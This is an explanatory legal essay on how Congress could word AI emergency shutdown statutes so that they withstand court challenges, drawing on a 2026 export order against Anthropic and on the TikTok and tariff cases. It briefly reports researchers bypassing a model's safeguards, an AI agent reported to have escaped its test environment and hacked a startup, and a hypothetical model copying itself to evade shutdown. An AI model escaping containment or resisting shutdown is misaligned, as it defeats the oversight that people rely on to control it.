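# Drafting AI emergency statutes to withstand litigation

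## How emergency orders against AI companies are challenged in court

An AI emergency statute lets officials who see an urgent danger issue a binding emergency order to a company at short notice. The order can require the company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system, or to preserve it for inspection. Congress has not yet passed such a statute. When federal officials wanted to act against an AI company in 2026, they used older laws on exports and government purchasing, and both times someone sued.

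Lawsuits are close to certain because a company earns nothing from a model that is offline. A judge may then have only days to decide whether the order stays in force. Much of that decision depends on the wording Congress chose long before to define what the agency may do, what it must find first, which court hears the case and what relief that court may grant.

In an invented example, a federal agency concludes that one developer's model can help people attack power grids. The agency's head signs an order (the "sample order") requiring the developer to stop serving the model for 30 days and to preserve its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

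### From signature to lawsuit

The developer can obey the order and sue, or refuse and raise its objections when the government tries to collect penalties. Refusing is risky if fines grow daily, so most companies would obey and sue.

Others can also sue in federal court if they have standing, which means the order caused them a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. A business that built its product on the suspended model would probably qualify.

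A company files its challenge in a federal district court, the ordinary trial court, unless Congress has named another court. It can usually choose among its home district, the place where the events happened and Washington, D.C. It usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The federal government is immune from suit unless it consents, and the APA gives that consent for claims that seek something other than money damages. Labeling an order a national-security measure does not by itself exempt it from the APA. Donohue (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* essay, finds that the APA covers a growing number of national-security measures and that courts have narrowed its exception for foreign affairs. However, the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an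 "agency" under the APA, so an order from the president personally would escape most of that review.

The developer would ask the court to set the order aside and forbid its enforcement. Because a ruling takes months, it would also ask for a stay or preliminary injunction to suspend the order during the case. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a case about export restrictions on a Chinese spinning mill, Judge Katsas recited the standard test for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

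Timing favors the government because a short emergency order can expire before a court makes a final ruling. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, normally for up to 14 days, and can extend it. But the government has 60 days to answer a complaint, twice the length of the 30-day sample order. In the spinning mill's case, more than eight months passed between the trial judge's refusal of an injunction and the appeals court's ruling on that refusal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The trial judge blocked the label early on, but the ruling that the measures were unlawful came only in late August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). For a 30-day order, then,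 nearly all of the litigation that matters is over interim relief. Once the order lapses, the government will argue that nothing remains to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur between the same parties, but the company has to show that its dispute qualifies.

### Five kinds of claim

The developer's complaint would probably combine several arguments, the most direct being that the agency lacked the power to issue the order. An agency has only the authority Congress gave it, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If the statute behind the sample order lets the agency restrict "transfers" of a model, the developer will argue that answering users' questions over the internet is not a transfer. Two doctrines strengthen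 this argument. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims power of vast economic or political significance. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency a guiding principle along with the power.

An agency that has the power must still use it rationally. The APA tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges read the file the agency had when it decided and ask whether its stated reasons connect the evidence to its choice. The developer would point to rival models with the same abilities, or to a less burdensome filter that would have dealt with the danger. This claim depends on the facts more than any other, and it is the first one lost when Congress withdraws APA review.

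Companies can also argue that an order violates their constitutional rights. Due process ordinarily entitles a company to learn the grounds for an order and to answer them. In a real emergency the government may act first and hear the company afterwards, so the parties dispute how soon that hearing must take place. A company can invoke the First Amendment because its model produces text, and because officials may be punishing it for its views. In the Pentagon case, Michigan Public reported, Judge Rita Lin said at a July hearing that the government's position seemed "at odds to me with the First Amendment".

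The developer may also argue that the order takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for a taking, and a severe enough regulation can count as one. The sample order lets the developer keep the weights but stops it from earning anything with them for a month. A company that wins on this ground normally gets money, but the order stays in effect. The Tucker Act, the statute that permits such suits, sends all but small claims to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, so the developer would have to litigate a second case in a different court.

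A company can also challenge the penalties or the procedure. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil fines for fraud through its in-house judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. An AI agency that imposed fines this way would face the same objection. Companies also argue that the official who decided their case did not validly hold office. They can also argue that the penalties are so heavy that nobody would risk testing the order in court, which the Supreme Court treated as a constitutional defect in *Ex parte Young* (1908).

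### Attacking the statute or attacking one order

Some of these claims challenge the statute itself, and others challenge only one order made under it. If the developer proves that the agency ignored evidence about its model, the court cancels the sample order, but the agency keeps its power and can compile a better record and sign a new order the next week. If the developer proves that Congress gave the agency no guiding principle, every order under that provision is at risk, including orders against other companies.

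A challenge to an emergency statute on its face is harder to win than a challenge to a particular order. Outside free-speech cases, the plaintiff must generally show that the statute has no valid application, under *United States v. Salerno* (1987). In free-speech cases, the plaintiff need only show that the statute's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A statute that plainly covers some true emergencies will usually survive a facial challenge, and most of the litigation will then concern particular orders.

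### What Congress controls

Congress has a great deal of control over these challenges. It defines the emergency power. It created the lower federal courts and can decide which of them hears a case, how soon a company must file and how quickly the judges should rule. It can narrow the remedies a court may grant, and it can set aside money for companies that suffer losses.

Congress cannot override constitutional rights by statute, and it probably cannot stop a company from asserting them in any court. The second limit is not fully settled, because the Supreme Court has mostly avoided the question by reading statutes narrowly. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a dismissed CIA employee sued under a law that let the agency's director fire people at his discretion. The Court held that the law ruled out review under the Administrative Procedure Act but did not bar the employee's constitutional claims,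 since barring them from every court would raise a serious constitutional question. Congress can therefore bar claims that a decision was arbitrary with far less legal risk than claims that it violated free speech.

### The export-control order of June 2026

In one episode, officials acted without a statute written for the purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The bar covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and had about 90 minutes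 to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of the affected customers.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Spencer Fane traces the order to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had found minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

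Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a section of the act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for this order, which also covered Canadians. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce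 undersecretary in charge, testified that the order went through no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

It is doubtful that the law reached this far, because a user of Fable types a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three published Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export, and to a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would grant the missing authority. The government's best reply is probably that access leaks the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not treat showing compiled code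 to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

These arguments would be strong in an ordinary APA case, but they might well lose under the export statute. With two exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts functions under that statute from the APA's chapters on procedure and judicial review. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, concluded in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) that this exemption also cancels the APA's waiver of immunity, which left the Commerce rule in that case beyond judicial review. The D.C. Circuit allows narrow ultra vires review, for action beyond an agency's legal powers, though one of its panels compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass. Katsas later explained in the spinning mill's case that the challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.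 Ordinary mistakes of interpretation or fact are not enough.

Several of the arguments against the June order had in effect already failed in that case. The mill's owners argued that Commerce had broken its own regulations, but the court doubted that such a breach could ever support an ultra vires claim. They also cited a pending bill as proof that existing law fell short, and the court answered that an unenacted bill creates no clear command. The court relied as well on a catch-all clause that lets the secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the act, and on the deference that judges owe the executive in foreign affairs. Having the better reading of the law therefore helps a company less when the court's review is weaker. The mill's appeal did not test constitutional claims, which are a separate matter.

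Anthropic could also have appealed inside the department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules, a company has 45 days to ask the undersecretary to reconsider. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the undersecretary agrees to pause it, and the only deadline for a decision is a "reasonable time". Because Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter himself, Anthropic would have been appealing to his subordinate.

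Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued in Washington, D.C., on June 23, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. It asked the court to vacate the order and called the harm to its business "existential". On June 26 Commerce dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls altogether, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export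 Controls in Law360* (2026). The shutdown lasted 18 days, less than half the time allowed for filing an internal appeal, and ended before any court ruled on its legality. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back, and Spencer Fane notes that its letter included no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice or a hearing.

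In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published by the legal site Lawfare three days into the shutdown, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more measured than many of the order's critics. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, and he separated three things that Commerce might be controlling: model weights, dangerous outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly shut out Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Dangerous outputs might count as controlled "technology", since the regulations define that word to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Access to the running model was the hardest to defend, because a blanket ban on it would make sense only as a precaution against failing safeguards, and the two sides disputed whether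 the safeguards were failing. The letter, which Bloomberg published a day later, targeted the models themselves and named no category of output, which removed the outputs theory, the most promising of the three.

Rozenshtein's larger complaint, which would hold even if the order was lawful, was that Commerce had switched off a major product with a letter that contained no standards, on contested technical facts, against a company already fighting the administration in court. If Washington means to treat advanced models this way, he argued, Congress has to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". Anthropic had asked for something similar in its statement, which accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statute. In July, two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a possible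 statute, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), they were responding to a different event, in which an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked a startup.

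## Stating the power in words that courts will enforce

An emergency statute has to give some official the power to issue the order. If the wording is too general, judges may conclude that Congress never meant it to cover anything as drastic as a shutdown, and if it sets no limits, they may conclude that Congress gave away its lawmaking power, which the Constitution forbids. The grant therefore has to be both specific and limited. In practice, overly general wording is much more dangerous. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has rejected at least five large executive programs because the statutes behind them did not authorize them, but it has not struck down a statute for delegating too much power to an agency since 1935.

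### How the major questions doctrine works

Ordinarily a judge looks for the best reading of the statute and upholds an order if that reading covers it. The major questions doctrine also requires clear authorization for the largest claims of power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh laid out the sequence in his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court case about President Trump's emergency tariffs. The judge first checks whether the statute's general words, read normally, would cover the action. If not, the government loses and the judge doesn't need to apply the doctrine. If so, the judge considers how much power the government is claiming, and requires clear authorization only if the claim is large enough.

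The Court has never set a dollar threshold for the major questions doctrine. It has applied the doctrine to an eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion and to the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, and a 30-day suspension of one AI model would probably fall far below either figure. But the justices also consider how much authority the government claims and what else that authority would allow. An agency could therefore trigger the doctrine if it defended the sample order by claiming a power to switch off any AI system in the country.

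Kavanaugh drew four tests of statutory clarity from earlier cases, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted the other way, largely accepted them but disputed the results. Judges are more suspicious when an agency discovers a new power in an old statute, when it has never read the statute that way before, when the subject lies outside its expertise, and when the supposed grant is cryptic or buried in a minor provision. A statute written for AI emergencies should pass all four tests. Congress does not need to use a particular word to do so. Gorsuch wrote that "tax on imported goods" would have authorized the tariffs as well as the word "tariff."

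The Court applied the doctrine in four cases between 2021 and 2023, three of them about responses to COVID-19:

- In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Centers for Disease Control had barred many evictions under a law that allows regulations "necessary" to prevent the spread of disease. The next sentence of that law lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court took the list as a guide to the kind of measure Congress had in mind and let landlords resume evictions.
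- In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the federal workplace-safety agency had required vaccination or regular testing for about 84 million workers. The Court held that a power to ensure safe working conditions covers hazards of the workplace, and that COVID-19 was mostly a hazard of life in general.
- In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court refused to read those words as a power to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.
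- In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the education secretary had used an emergency power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules in order to cancel debt. The government argued that judges should read emergency statutes generously, because their whole purpose is to give officials discretion. The Court disagreed.

General words are sometimes enough. On the day it blocked the workplace rule, the Court upheld a vaccine mandate for health workers in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), under a statute that never mentions vaccines. The health department already set many safety conditions for the hospitals it funds, so the mandate looked like an extension of its usual work, but no agency has a comparable history of switching off AI models.

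Failed bills can also count against the government. In *West Virginia*, the majority noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass the kind of program the agency had created. The spinning mill's owners made a similar argument about a pending bill without success, but export controls get much weaker review. If Congress debates an AI shutdown power, votes it down, and an agency then claims the same power under an older law, challengers will cite the failed bill.

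### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. Its nine verbs (investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent, prohibit) apply to eleven kinds of dealings, including importation, in property that foreigners have an interest in. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on nearly all imports. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. His lawyers argued that the authority came from the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the act.

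On February 20, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed on how to read the text. IEEPA's list of powers is long and specific, yet it mentions neither tariffs nor duties. "Regulate" is a broad word, but the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually caps the rate, limits the duration or requires an investigation first. Justice Elena Kagan combined the statute's nine verbs with its eleven objects and found that none of the 98 combinations besides the disputed one raises revenue.

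The government argued that because IEEPA lets the president compel imports or prohibit them altogether, it must also allow milder measures in between, such as tariffs. The majority rejected this because a tariff, however mild, is a different kind of power. Kavanaugh thought this absurd, since the president could now block every import from China but could not charge one dollar on any of them. Under the majority's reasoning, a power to shut a model down probably includes a power to shut it down for some users, which is the same act on a smaller scale. But drafters could not safely assume that it includes a power to charge the developer a fee or demand a copy of the weights. Congress has to list milder measures too if they differ in kind from the severe ones.

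The six justices split evenly over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett applied it and made no exception for emergencies. Roberts pointed out that the president could gain the power by declaring an emergency, and that Congress would then need a veto-proof majority to end it. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the act settled the case. Jackson added that the committee reports behind the act describe a power to freeze and control foreign property and never suggest a power to tax.

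Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, relied mainly on history. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, a court had upheld it under an earlier act with the same words, and Congress had then copied those words into IEEPA. Kavanaugh read this history as clear authorization for tariffs. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives the president broad discretion.

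Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the case weakened the major questions doctrine. Kagan reached the same result as Roberts for essentially the same reasons without using the doctrine, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without it. Barrett now describes the doctrine as ordinary interpretation that takes account of context, which Levin regards as nominal support at best.

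He is probably right about the doctrine's role in this case, but the votes look different for a domestic dispute. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of the doctrine, and he and the two justices who joined his dissent objected mainly to its use against tariffs. If the sample order reached the Court as a domestic matter, five justices might well insist on clear authorization, and Barrett would expect Congress to have made so large a decision itself. If the Court treated the order as foreign affairs, the three dissenters would drop the doctrine and Kagan's group would not use it in any case, so six justices would just read the text. Congress cannot know which kind of case it will get, so the cautious course is to write for Gorsuch, the most demanding reader, because words specific enough for him should satisfy the others.

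Since the ruling, the president has reimposed some of the tariffs under other statutes. Another essay from the same journal, *Trade Regulation by Emergency*, points out that those statutes require findings, procedures and time limits that IEEPA lacks, which probably explains why the administration preferred IEEPA.

### TikTok in 2020 and 2024

Officials had already overreached under IEEPA with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In August 2020 Trump used the act to order a ban on transactions with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the Commerce Department then told American companies to stop distributing the app and providing services to it. IEEPA's general words were broad enough for this, but its exceptions bar the president from using the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of informational materials such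 as films, photographs and artworks.

Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the removal of TikTok from app stores in September 2020, hours before it was to take effect. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the remaining restrictions in October, in a suit by three people who made videos for the app, and Nichols blocked them too in December. The government argued that it was regulating business deals and that any effect on speech was incidental. The judges replied that the purpose of the ban was to stop Americans from exchanging videos and messages on TikTok, and that the word "indirectly" covers that. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021, before any appeals court ruled on them.

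In the TikTok law of 2024, Congress instead named TikTok and ByteDance, prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app, gave the owner 270 days to sell, and defined the kind of sale that would lift the ban. For other apps, it required a presidential determination after public notice and a report to Congress. The challengers could no longer argue that the government lacked statutory power, so they argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in January 2025.

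IEEPA would be a poor basis for the sample order. It covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and an American developer could dispute that such an interest exists. A chatbot's answers to people abroad also look much like informational materials, which IEEPA exempts. An AI statute should therefore state how it relates to the older exceptions, because a challenger will otherwise argue that those exceptions apply to it too.

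### Who decides what a word means

The parties will dispute some of a statute's words however carefully it is drafted, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did over "supply chain risk". *Loper Bright* ended the advantage agencies had in such disputes since *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984). Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it is old and consistent, but they do not have to follow it.

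This makes gaps in a statute riskier. Suppose Congress allows an order when a developer has suffered a "loss of control" over a model but doesn't define the phrase. The agency might think it covers a model that briefly ignored an instruction to stop, while the developer might say it covers only a model that nobody can switch off. Before 2024, the agency's view would probably have prevailed if it was reasonable. Now a judge will decide what the phrase means, perhaps within days and with little technical background.

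Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable" that leaves room for judgment. Courts then check whether the agency stayed within that authority and reasoned properly. The AI Kill Switch Act would make some use of this approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, and the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions annually. Definitions made in advance by rule are also easier to defend than ones an agency adopts when it signs an order.

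The same technique does not work for the central grant of power. A clause letting the agency define "emergency measure" however it likes would save Congress from having to choose a definition, but it would invite the objection that Congress had delegated all the important decisions.

### How much Congress may hand over

That objection rests on the nondelegation doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court most recently explained the guiding principle it requires in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund at a rate set by the commission, which reached 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue in early 2022. The challengers argued that a power to raise money needs a numerical cap.

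The Court rejected the challenge 6–3 in an opinion by Kagan. Congress has to make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, and the Court found both in the statute. The commission may collect only what is "sufficient" for the subsidies, a word that sets both a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling was meaningful because Congress had also specified who was to benefit and what kinds of service qualified. SCOTUSblog quotes Kagan as calling these "ascertainable and meaningful guideposts". The challengers' test would have had the odd result of upholding a statute with an enormous numerical cap but striking down one with tight standards in words.

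The test is lenient. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that only two statutes have ever failed it, both in 1935. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog suggests that the justices have lost interest in a stricter version because the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine already address their worries about excessive delegation.

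An AI statute faces somewhat more legal risk than this record suggests. Kagan's opinion repeated an older principle that Congress must give more guidance when the power it delegates could affect the whole national economy. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have been stricter. Thomas's separate dissent in the tariff case, which no other justice joined, is more worrying still for an AI drafter, although it favored the president. He argued that Congress may delegate power over foreign trade almost without limit, because importing is a privilege, but may not delegate the power to make rules for taking away life, liberty or property at home, however clearly it words the statute. Under that view, Congress would seem unable to delegate a power to make an American company stop using its own model.

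One of the two statutes that failed in 1935 resembles a badly drafted AI power. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had authorized the president to prohibit interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas. The authorized action was clear, but Congress had not specified when the president should take it or what he was meant to achieve. An AI emergency statute therefore needs to specify when and for what purpose the government may act, as well as which actions it may take.

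### A vague clause and a list

Take two invented versions of the power behind the sample order. The vague one reads: "The Secretary may take any action necessary regarding artificial intelligence." The other is longer:

> If the Secretary finds that a covered model is causing, or is about to cause, mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure, the Secretary may order its developer to do any of the following, to the extent sufficient to end that danger: stop inference; suspend access; halt training; preserve weights; delete weights.

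Judges would probably read the vague clause, "any action necessary," more narrowly than its literal meaning, which includes everything. In *Nebraska* Barrett described a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Two days at an amusement park would fit the words, but few people would think the parent had agreed to it. Similarly, the clause would probably cover reports and inspections more surely than a nationwide shutdown. If judges accepted the literal meaning, the clause would have no stated purpose or limit, which is the fault the Court found in *Panama Refining*.

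The government's one useful precedent would be *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Court unanimously allowed license fees on imported oil under a statute that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. Roberts distinguished that case from the tariff case partly because IEEPA has no such language. But unlike the vague AI clause, which is similarly broad, the oil statute gave the president a defined task. It also applied only after an official had investigated and found a threat to national security.

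The longer clause is much safer, although each of its verbs still needs work. "Stop inference" means the developer must stop using the trained model to produce outputs. It is the clearest basis for the sample order and avoids the June dispute over whether answering a question counts as an export. The clause should specify whether it covers the developer's internal use. It should also cover cloud companies that run copies for their customers, since an order addressed only to the developer may not bind them.

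"Suspend access" is narrower, because the model may keep running for people who still have access. It suits cases where the danger comes from one group of users. If the agency should also have the power to require a filter or slow the service down, the drafter should add "limit" or "restrict", because changing what a model does for its users is arguably not a suspension.

"Halt training" has to cover more than the first large training run, since developers keep adjusting a model afterwards. A developer could also stop one run and continue from a saved copy under another name. Better wording would prohibit any further change to the weights of the named model or of a successor built from them.

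"Preserve weights" requires the developer to keep something, while the first three verbs require it to stop doing something. A court could not easily derive a duty to preserve from a power to suspend, even though the burden on the developer is light. Investigators will probably also want the logs and earlier versions, so the statute should list them too. If the government wants to examine the weights itself, Congress should authorize that separately, since handing over a file is a quite different burden from keeping it.

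"Delete weights" is the hardest power to justify because it is irreversible and destroys what may be the company's most valuable property. In his opinion in the tariff case, Gorsuch cites *Kirk v. Nowill*, an English decision of 1786 about a company of cutlers that had broad power to regulate its members and used it to seize badly made forks. Lord Mansfield held that a power to confiscate was extraordinary and that Parliament had to grant it expressly. Listing deletion in the statute meets that requirement, but a sensible statute would also reserve it for cases in which suspension has failed or plainly cannot work. Otherwise, the most extreme power in the clause would influence how judges view the rest.

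The trigger supplies most of the guiding principle, because it defines when the agency should act and what harm it should prevent. The AI Kill Switch Act, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes it, would allow an order after an incident such as a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A court can easily apply numbers like these. But neither trigger would clearly support the sample order, in which the model works as designed, people might use it to attack power grids, and nobody has yet died. The phrase "about to cause" in the invented clause covers that case, but the parties would then argue over how close the danger must be.

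Naming a decision-maker helps with the test of expertise. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the decision to the homeland security secretary, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, which is easier to defend than a power that no single agency clearly holds. Giving it to the president would be riskier for anyone who wants ordinary judicial review, because of the ruling in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*. Outside experts can advise the secretary but should not decide. In *Consumers' Research* the Court accepted a private company's role in running the subsidy fund because the commission kept the final say. This matters for AI because the people best able to judge a model may work for a competitor.

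The word "sufficient", borrowed from the subsidy statute, sets the ceiling in the invented clause. If cutting off one customer would end the danger, the secretary may not shut down the whole model. The definition of a covered model also limits the power, and a maximum duration would limit it further. Gorsuch gave a good example of such limits in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which he discussed. The statute in that case let the president ban only arms sales, and only to two countries at war with each other, after he found that a ban might help restore peace and consulted other American governments. The Court upheld it one year after *Panama Refining*.

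### Emergencies that nobody foresaw

The serious objection to a list is that the next emergency may require a power it omits. Suppose a model copies itself to rented servers around the world. The developer could obey orders using all five verbs in good faith and the copies would keep running, because the useful steps would be revoking passwords, warning the hosting companies and helping trace the copies. Members of Congress cannot predict such needs, and Kagan has argued in dissent that this is why they delegate in broad terms to people who know more. Kavanaugh made a similar point about IEEPA, which he read as Congress's deliberate choice to equip presidents for dangers that are hard to foresee.

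Congress can partly solve this by ending the list with a residual clause, such as "and any similar measure necessary to stop the model from operating". Judges usually interpret such a clause in light of the items before it. In the eviction case, the disease-control statute listed measures such as fumigation, and the Court refused to read its residual clause as authorizing a ban on evictions. Revoking a runaway model's passwords would probably qualify because it closely resembles stopping inference, but seizing a data center would not. Congress could also let the agency add measures to the list by rule, within stated limits and before any emergency, so that they would be settled policy by the time a court reviewed them.

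An agency may still one day need a measure that is neither on the list nor similar to anything on it. But the vague clause would not reliably authorize that measure either, because the agency would be claiming a drastic new power under general words. The Court refused such claims during a pandemic in the eviction, vaccine and student-debt cases.

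## Findings, tailoring and fair process

A clear grant of power answers the claim that the agency lacked authority, but not constitutional claims. Congress probably cannot keep those out of court, but it can prepare for them through the wording of the statute and the evidence lawmakers collect before passing it. Both mattered a great deal when TikTok, ByteDance and several groups of users challenged the TikTok law.

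### How the TikTok law survived

The outcome of a free-speech case often depends on how much the court requires the government to prove. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its measure serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work about as well. Few laws pass this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the measure need only serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Courts generally reserve strict scrutiny for "content-based" laws, which restrict speech because of its topic or message.

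The government gave two reasons for the TikTok law. China could use its hold over ByteDance to collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and to secretly manipulate what they saw. The concern about data is unrelated to the content of any video, though the concern about manipulation arguably depends on it.

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on December 6, 2024. The government had argued that the First Amendment did not apply at all. Judges Douglas Ginsburg and Neomi Rao disagreed, because selecting videos for viewers is a form of speech and the law singled out one company that does it. They assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the law passed even that test. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have used intermediate scrutiny, partly because Congress has restricted foreign control of mass communications since the Radio Act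 of 1912.

The majority called its conclusion "fact-bound" and gave the most weight to the years of negotiation. In 2021 and 2022, by TikTok's count, it had at least 14 meetings or calls with federal officials, gave nine written presentations and exchanged 15 emails with them. Its last offer would have limited ByteDance's access to American data, had Oracle inspect the source code, and let the government shut the platform down in certain circumstances. Officials rejected it because some data would still reach China and because they doubted they could detect violations. TikTok wanted further proceedings on the facts of this offer. The D.C. Circuit replied that the two sides mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough, which was a judgment for the political branches.

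The judges also deferred to the government on the threat. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But it did have evidence that ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's demand, and the court accepted the government's prediction that the company would try to comply if China asked for the same in the United States.

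Six weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) reached the same result with a less demanding test. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, then used intermediate scrutiny and relied only on the concern about data. They reasoned that the law was content-neutral on its face because TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos. Congress could single out TikTok because the company held enormous amounts of personal data and was exposed to a hostile government. The challengers proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and the rejected agreement as alternatives, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the mildest measure that would work. It also helped that a sale would lift the ban.

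TikTok replied with the good argument that the concern about manipulation tainted the whole law. The Supreme Court relied mainly on a House committee report to answer it. The report dealt overwhelmingly with data and recounted five years of government action on the subject, so the justices concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of concerns about data alone. They added that they were especially wary of second-guessing Congress's motives when the House had voted 352–65 and the Senate 79–18.

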